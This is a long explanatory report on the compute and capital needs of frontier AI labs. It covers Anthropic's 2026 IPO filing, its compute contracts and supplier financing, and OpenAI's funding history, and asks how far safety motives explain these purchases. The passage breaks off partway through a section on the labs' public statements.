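# The compute and capital needs of frontier AI labs, and how far safety explains them

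## What frontier labs buy, and the safety reasons they give for it

Frontier AI labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their largest need is "compute", the chip time they use to train, test and run their models. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. To pay for compute, labs raise money from investors and sign long contracts with data centre owners. Several say they need the compute partly for safety, meaning to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is hard to establish how much of the buying safety explains, partly because the claim can mean several things.

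### Compute and its uses

The basic product is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a common unit of comparison, and Epoch AI converts each lab's mix of chips into "H100 equivalents". A data centre houses thousands of chips, links them so that they can work on one job, and supplies power and cooling, so labs also give their size in gigawatts. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold over the same period, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' fleets.

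A frontier lab uses its computing hardware mainly for experiments, final training runs, and inference. Experiments come first and include small trial runs, tests of new methods, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that are never released. The final training run produces the model that the lab releases. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, mostly for paying customers.

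*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12% and 23%. The error bars are wide, and the shares are of dollars rather than calculations, but the estimates suggest that all three companies spent most of this money finding out what to train. Inference takes additional compute, and according to reported figures used by Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

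Safety work shares chips with a lab's other work and is part of all three uses of compute. It includes the part of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, experiments on how models misbehave, and the filters that run while a model serves customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) sketched what a lab's public breakdown of its compute might look like. Their hypothetical lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research (work meant to make models able to do more), 19% for serving customers, 4% for safeguard filters and 4% for research that does not advance capability, while 7% sits idle.

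The shares can change from day to day. Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, covers the daily meetings in which the company divides its chips between model development, internal use and customers. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and a customer's coding task in the afternoon, so an order for chips doesn't determine how they will be used.

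### Why labs order years ahead

Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune's (2026) account of an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so a lab has to guess now how many customers it will have then. Suppliers have also tightened their terms. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes cloud providers that demand multiyear contracts with upfront payments often as high as 30%, and sometimes a guarantor. Waiting also costs money, since the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year.

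Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion this year and expects $30 billion in two years. To serve that business, it signs a four-year compute contract at $20 billion a year, or $80 billion in all. If the supplier wants 30% down, the lab owes $24 billion immediately, more than twice its yearly revenue, before any of the expected growth has happened. It has to raise that money from investors or lenders, who will want to know why it needs so much.

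A lab can get into serious trouble by buying either too much compute or too little. Amodei gave an extreme example of buying too much. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could pass $1 trillion by the time the data centres were ready, and the company could in theory commit a similar amount to them. But if it did so and revenue came to "only" $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an unofficial summary of the podcast interview, Rao said that a lab that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier.

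Some companies respond by contracting for more computing capacity than they expect to need. If customer demand falls short, the lab must still pay for the chips, and research is an obvious use for them. Safety research might gain a lot of computing power this way, but that would not show why the lab ordered the chips.

### Four arguments from safety

Some dangers may not exist in small models at all. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would deceive its supervisors learns little from one too weak to keep up a lie. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests the case for frontier models on four grounds:

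- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.
- Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly claims that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

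This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, and much of their work requires the models' internals and training process as well as a chat window. It is less clear that their employer must also build the models, since a lab that has one could give outside researchers access. Anthropic acknowledged one risk of building them, which is that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The argument also doesn't directly justify buying chips to serve customers, except that customers' payments can fund training.

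Safety work can also use compute. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working on its main internal platform at any one time. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that the company screens every action before the agent takes it, and that it made more than a billion of these decisions that month. Where a second model does the screening, each check uses compute, and the total grows with the number of agents. Agents can also do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a trial in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of the target performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If that result carries over to other problems, a shortage of chips would limit how much safety research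 a lab can do.

But the trial used only about $18,000 of compute. Nearly 28,000 projects of that size would use 1% of a $50 billion budget. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research usually needs less compute than training huge frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The argument is much stronger as a forecast of a time when labs run automated safety research and monitoring on a vast scale than as a description of the present.

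Another argument is that careful labs need to lead. A lab might test every model for whether it would help someone make a weapon, and hold back those that would, while its rival does neither. If the careful lab has fewer chips, its models will be worse, customers and governments will go to the rival, and its testing will protect hardly anyone. Anthropic calls its own position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the front. The wording comes from a passage quoted by an online commenter, kouteiheika, who mocked it, arguing that a company that helps the US military has no business talking about safety.

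The comment is scoffing, but it challenges a premise the argument needs, which is that the lab is more careful than the others and will stay so when care costs it money. The bet also requires that powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without this lab. If the lab's entry speeds up everyone's work, the case for the bet is weaker.

Under this argument, a careful lab needs enough compute to keep up with its rivals, so the amount depends on what they buy, and the lab cannot stop at any fixed amount while they continue. Anthropic's stated position is consistent with this. The Decoder reports that the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

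The last argument is that building steadily is safer than pausing and then leaping ahead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favors a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans) because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. A pause could disrupt that transition by creating a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that somebody could suddenly use to train far larger models. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If labs use the chips as they become available, each year's models get twice the compute of the previous year's. If labs pause for three years while chip production continues, the first lab to resume can increase its compute eightfold in one step, and nobody will have had any practice with the models in between.

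That is a reason to use existing chips, but a poor reason to order new ones, because an order that leads a manufacturer to make more chips adds to the stock that makes a leap possible. The stock outside the labs is also large. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest was presumably being used for other work, but a buyer with enough money could redirect some of it, whatever any one lab had done.

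### What "for safety" can mean

When a lab says "We need this compute for safety," it could be answering at least three questions. The *attribution question* is what the compute was used for. The *counterfactual question* is whether the lab would have sought the same resources without the safety reason. The *sufficiency question* is how much compute the stated safety aim needs.

A hypothetical lab asks investors for 100 units of compute, gets them, and uses 10 for safety work, so the answer to the attribution question is 10. If the sales forecast alone would have led the board to order 98, the safety reason added 2 units to the order. If the safety team's programme needed 25 units to be carried out properly, the lab fell 15 short. The figures 10, 2 and 25 are all true of the same lab in the same year, so a spokesman or a critic can cite whichever suits them.

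The counterfactual figure can also be larger than the one in the accounts. Suppose the founders started the lab only because they were afraid of AI, and would otherwise have stayed in university posts. Safety still gets 10 units in the accounts, but without the safety reason there would have been no lab and no request, so the counterfactual figure rises from 2 to 100.

How much is enough also depends on which of the four arguments the lab is relying on. If the aim is only to carry out the safety team's programme, 25 units are enough. If the team must study a frontier model that the lab has to train itself, training adds 40 units, for a total of 65. If the aim is to stay ahead of a careless rival, nobody can give a figure without examining the rival's fleet.

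So far disclosure has gone furthest on attribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, which would help the public see how the chips were used. It would not show what a lab would have bought otherwise, or how much would have been enough. The share attributed to safety also depends on how a lab classifies its work. Soni reports that Anthropic classifies work as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, so a lab that did the same work but used a looser rule would report a larger safety share. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work exactly and would rather overcount capability work than undercount it.

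### How two motives lead to one request

A lab motivated by safety and a purely commercial lab could both ask investors for the same amount and spend a tenth of it on safety, without either having to lie. The safety-motivated lab trains a frontier model to study it. Training costs billions, so the lab sells access to the model, and then it needs chips to serve its customers. The commercial lab trains a frontier model because it wants to sell the best one on the market. It pays for safety tests and monitoring because its customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or leaks their secrets. The same people can also have both motives, and may not know which one explains their decisions.

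A lab's choices when chips are scarce don't necessarily show whether it puts safety ahead of profit. Rao said in the podcast interview that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. The company appears to be giving up sales for something it values more. But Rao also said that the returns to having the most capable model are extremely high, especially among business customers, so a company seeking long-term profit would keep the same minimum. The minimum also covers model development in general, so safety research is guaranteed a share only if the lab sets one.

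The same difficulty arises even when a company says safety is its whole purpose. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) puts the company's reported funding at $8 billion. The company says it plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so it too needs compute for capability work. The investors who valued it at $32 billion presumably also expect the product to sell.

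## What company accounts and contracts show about costs

A lab's accounts show what it bought, from whom, and how firmly it committed to pay, though they can't settle why its managers ordered the chips. Until recently, outsiders had to estimate most of this. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes it as the clearest view yet of how companies building the most advanced models pay for them. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the public still relies on its announcements, outside estimates and leaks.

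### What a training run costs

To estimate the cost of a training run, one starts with the number of operations it needs. Dividing that by the number a chip really performs in an hour gives chip-hours, and multiplying by an hourly price gives dollars:

*cost = (operations needed ÷ operations per chip per hour) × price per chip-hour*

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, but in a long training run it might reach only 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The run needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. At a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $174 million. If rents rise by 60%, as H100 rents recently did in one year, the same run costs about $278 million.

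A lab that owns its chips counts part of their purchase price as a cost of the run instead. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and the lab writes the hardware off over four years. The 30,000 chips cost $1.2 billion, and 96 days is 6.6% of four years, so the run's share is $79 million. Electricity adds about $8 million if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hundred staff at $500,000 each for a year add $50 million, bringing the total to $137 million.

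The owner had to raise $1.2 billion before it could start. That is almost nine times its cost of training, though neither figure is exaggerated.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues applied methods like these to real models and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about eightyfold in five years. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up only 2–6% of the total. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

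That work is now mainly useful as history, and final runs account for only a small part of a lab's costs. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. If final runs took about a tenth of the research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated, they cost something like $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion of research and development spending covered any safety experiments, along with a much larger number of experiments on making models better. An outsider can't detect either kind of experiment by counting released models.

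### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The figures for the first half of the year are the most useful for separating research from sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compared them with the same months of 2025 and estimated two amounts that Anthropic did not report.

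| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

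The last row is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. The serving and free-access figures are the most Anthropic could have spent on those uses, so the last row is a minimum. It comes to 66% of all compute in the first half of 2026, compared with about 50% a year earlier.

The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so it is not a research budget in the ordinary sense. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Some of that code presumably runs billing systems and customer apps.

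Still, the split shows that research and development was the main source of Anthropic's $693 million operating loss, and so of its need for outside money. Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled, so Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to the partners that resell Claude. If Anthropic had stopped training new models in January, it would have made a large profit for the half-year, at least until customers left for a rival's newer model.

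The low serving share was also partly a choice. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has, so customers would have paid to use the chips it kept for research. This is consistent with Rao's account of a minimum reserved for model development.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Revenue was therefore about $1.70 per dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter but still far above the $0.40 of early 2025.

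Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customer demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme in the same quarter, the company would have made an operating profit.

The $5 billion purchase is one of the few with a public explanation, which was customer demand. But the same chips can be used for research or for serving customers, so Anthropic could have moved some from research to customers and bought less. Research and sales together caused the shortage, and the purchase price doesn't show how much each contributed.

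Anthropic's net losses are much larger and have little to do with compute. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, the shares that noteholders could claim became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

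Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It needed more capital because of the contracts it had signed, not to cover past spending.

### The contracts

The table below lists the large agreements that Anthropic named in its filings. The terms come from Tom's Hardware. Google's amount is the revised minimum in the November amendment, which Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported.

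| Partner | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, unless Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
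| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | No, except for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | Roughly $41.3 billion | Until 2034 | Only in part: $34.9 billion is cancellable by either company if Lambda can't secure a site in time |
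| Google and others (later chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; no fixed dollar commitment |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | No, unless AMD seriously breaches the contract; no fixed dollar commitment |

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic promised Google $10 billion for a period but used only $8 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $2 billion. The SpaceX agreement is an expensive way to get chips, at about $3.1 billion a month according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), but Anthropic can stop paying at short notice.

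Firm contracts make it expensive for a lab to pause. Anthropic has already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). During a longer pause, it would still be paying for capacity it had ordered to train and serve new models. It might use that capacity for safety research or to serve older models, but it would lose much of the growth it was counting on to pay for it. A lab that expected to pause would have good reason to prefer contracts like the one with SpaceX, even at a higher price. Contracts on those terms make up about a fifth of the total value of contracts with a stated dollar amount.

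### Why the totals run from $518 billion to $895 billion

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave several totals for Anthropic's commitments, and the differences come mostly from what each total counts.

The $518 billion figure came first, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from 29 September, describes it as the least that Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade. The report breaks the total into $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. However, the xAI figure was a maximum, on a contract that Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice. Leaving out xAI and AMD gives about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic said it could not cancel or would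 owe regardless of use.

By the time Anthropic filed publicly in October, it had enlarged the SpaceX and Microsoft contracts and added others, but it left the overall total blank. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that the table for this total was empty in the first confidential draft and five amendments. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) calculated a total by adding $417 billion of agreements to the estimated $125–150 billion for later chips. She described the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, said Anthropic had committed the money after that date. The second account fits better with SpaceX contracts that began in May.

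Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, reported a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. Adding up every named contract in the October filing at the top of its range, including the two with no fixed dollar commitment, gives the same total. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautioned against treating a total that mixes fixed and unfixed commitments as a measure of fixed liabilities.

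The November amendment gave the first company total, $895.4 billion through 2045. It is higher than the newspapers' tally even though it leaves out $150–175 billion of expected payments with no fixed dollar commitment. The named contracts with dollar amounts add up to about $644 billion, so they don't account for roughly $250 billion of the total. Some of that may be leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power for data centres and Anthropic takes more direct control of the chips. On 10 November, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported a third total, $900.9 billion.

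About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is still subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae. Subtracting it leaves $682 billion that is comparatively firm. Adding the payments that the total excludes gives between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion. Estimates of how much Anthropic must pay and how much it may buy can therefore differ by nearly $400 billion, even when they are based on the same document.

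How much money Anthropic needs soon depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. In its profitable quarter, the second of 2026, Anthropic spent 48% of its sales on compute. At that ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $220 billion to pay $105 billion a year. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October.

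Anthropic has signed contracts that make financial sense only if its sales roughly triple. This is strong evidence that expected commercial growth determined most of the contracts' size. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's purpose, since a lab that wanted to stay at the frontier for safety reasons would also need those sales.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Much of Anthropic's capital comes from companies that sell it computing. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Both also resell Claude to their cloud customers and build competing models. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

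Critics describe deals in which a supplier invests in a lab that then buys from it as circular. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab then signs a $50 billion contract with it, the lab's first $10 billion of payments returns the supplier's own money as sales. The supplier also owns part of the lab, and the lab still has to find the other $40 billion elsewhere.

The charge has some merit, but the loop is too small to account for all of Anthropic's orders. The $41 billion that Amazon and Google had invested is about 18% of the $231 billion that Anthropic has promised them. The further $35 billion that they have committed subject to conditions would raise the share to a third. Customers and other investors have to provide the rest.

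Funding from suppliers reduces the cash a lab initially needs from others, but it can also encourage larger orders. Amazon, Google and Broadcom have offered up to a combined $77 billion more in convertible notes, much of it dependent on hardware. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an Amazon credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, a UA.News summary of reporting by Fortune, notes that Google and AMD also link some of their funding to leases or the start of operations. A lab that orders fewer chips from these companies may therefore be able to raise less money from them.

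The most direct example is Broadcom's $42 billion share of the notes, which Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to cover quarterly payments on its chip leases. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

Broadcom also partly guarantees loans that do not appear as Anthropic's own borrowing. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion,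 and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

Lenders can charge less for a loan with such a guarantee, and Anthropic gets chips it might otherwise be unable to finance. But Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. Anthropic told investors that some of its computing providers also depend on outside financing, and that they might deliver late or not at all if it becomes unavailable.

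Supplier investment is weak evidence for or against a lab having safety motives. Broadcom earns money when Anthropic leases chips, so it would have a reason to help finance them whether Anthropic wanted them for safety tests or for writing advertisements. Money from an investor with nothing to sell to the lab would be stronger evidence, although that investor might also only be betting on growth.

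Anthropic says that selling shares to the public could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. It priced its initial public offering on 18 November at $83 a share. The Tech Portal reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that a private placement, in which selected investors buy shares directly, raised another $26 billion. It lists the buyers in the placement as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC; Al-Ahed News' *Anthropic Sets Record $81.34 Billion IPO at $83 Per Share* (2026) adds the memory maker Micron. All of these companies sell computing or make hardware for it, so even in the largest share offering on record, the supply chain provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total.

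About $2 billion of the proceeds went to existing shareholders and roughly $105 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, which brings its total to about $237 billion, a little over half of the commitments due by the end of 2030.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has also filed for a public offering, but confidentially. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026. The company's plans are known mainly from announcements and leaks. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

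The two OpenAI figures cover different periods, and it is unclear from them how much the company could cancel. The $600 billion is more comparable to the $447.5 billion that Anthropic has to pay by the end of 2030. However, it is a spending target from an unnamed source, while Anthropic's figure is a sum of contracts in a document for which the company is legally liable. The $500 billion Stargate data centre project is another common comparison, but a worse one, because OpenAI expects to share those costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA.

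OpenAI also raises money from its suppliers. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and it closed the round the next month at $122 billion. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell OpenAI computing hardware or services, accounted for $80 billion.

Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with money from their other businesses, but they have also sought money from investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion. These sums are not directly comparable to Anthropic's contracts, because these companies also buy computing for search, advertising and cloud customers.

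Adding up different companies' commitments can also count the same computing capacity twice. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that the five largest cloud and data centre companies have $2.8 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. Some of those commitments pay for data centres that will serve Anthropic. If Google leased a building for $10 billion and sold its capacity to Anthropic for $12 billion, adding the two would give $22 billion of commitments for one building.

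xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June, before underwriters bought additional shares. A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, describes the company as training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the first Colossus site to Anthropic. At that point, in May, the price was $1.25 billion a month. The capacity one frontier lab doesn't use for its own models can thus go to a competitor within weeks, whatever reason anyone gave when SpaceX ordered the chips.

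### Where safety would appear in the accounts

Anthropic divides its main operating costs into cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. All three include compute, and none is specific to safety. A filter that blocks dangerous answers to paying customers would presumably fall under cost of revenue, and an experiment on whether a model deceives its supervisors under research and development, along with training the next Claude.

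The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the responsible development of AI as part of the company's legal purpose but gives no budget for it. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and according to Tom's Hardware, the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Investors can work out from the published accounts that at least $5.93 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use in six months, but not even roughly how much of that went to safety research.

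## What labs have told the public, investors and one another

The accounts can't show why a lab ordered its chips, so the next evidence is what its leaders have said about needing them. Their statements appear in blog posts, funding announcements, investor presentations, emails to each other and, in Anthropic's case, a prospectus. These texts can show which reasons a lab gave to which audience, but they can't establish its motive, because someone who talks to recruits about safety and to investors about market share may mean both. The most useful comparisons are between statements the same people made to different audiences at about the same time.

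### OpenAI's case for billions

OpenAI published some of its founders' early emails in 2024, in reply to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later started xAI. Musk's lawyers put other emails into the court record. Each side chose emails that helped its case, so the sample is biased, but both sets give similar reasons for needing money.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This argument relies mainly on competition, with safety in the background. That November, Musk urged the founders to announce much more than $100 million, so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI launched in December with $1 billion of pledges and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in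 the next few years. It later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI used the $1 billion figure to signal to rivals and recruits that it was serious, and the figure had little to do with any estimate of what safe AI would cost.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and that a nonprofit couldn't raise it. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google's DeepMind without a dramatic change in resources, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". His argument was about scale and competition, not safety.

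OpenAI gave the public much the same reason three months later, when it announced a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to scale much faster than planned. This would require investing billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Investors' returns would be capped, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The money was meant to serve a mission that included safety, but in public, as in private, OpenAI justified the amount by the need to scale.

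Investors seem to have cared a good deal about the limits. The cap allowed the earliest investors up to 100 times their money, and later ones bargained for better terms. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, investors in two later rounds reportedly gained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Altman defended dropping the cap in a letter to staff, writing that the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI effort looked likely. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that in October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The clawback terms are evidence of what those investors wanted, but they don't show what OpenAI's leaders wanted, beyond a willingness to accept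 such terms to get the money.

One document from the lawsuit reveals more about motive because its writer wasn't trying to persuade anyone. In a private diary from 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The diary became public in January 2026, and OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted it selectively. The line is good evidence that personal wealth was on Brockman's mind while the founders argued over a for-profit company, but it doesn't rule out other motives or show how much compute OpenAI needed.

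### Altman's argument for going fast

Altman made an argument based on safety in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a public essay of February 2023. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, because an early start would mean a smaller compute overhang and might make it easier for labs to coordinate. He added that safety progress should grow relative to capability progress, but gave neither a target ratio nor a way to measure it.

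Within a year the press reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this would enlarge the overhang that Altman had wanted to keep small. The new chips would not accumulate into an unused stock if labs kept using all of them, but then labs could no longer pause safely if a model turned out to be dangerous.

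The plans for chips don't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's critique of the essay, compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act on climate change later and keeps drilling in the meantime. The oil company's executives might be lying, or they might be honest but led by their profits to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. The second possibility is harder for readers of these statements to detect, because the executives would pass any test of sincerity while their safety reasons still depended on what was good for business.

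### Three audiences in the spring of 2023

Between March and May 2023, Anthropic gave three accounts of why it needed frontier models. One was *Core views on AI safety*, published in March, which gave its research reasons for building them. It also said Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress.

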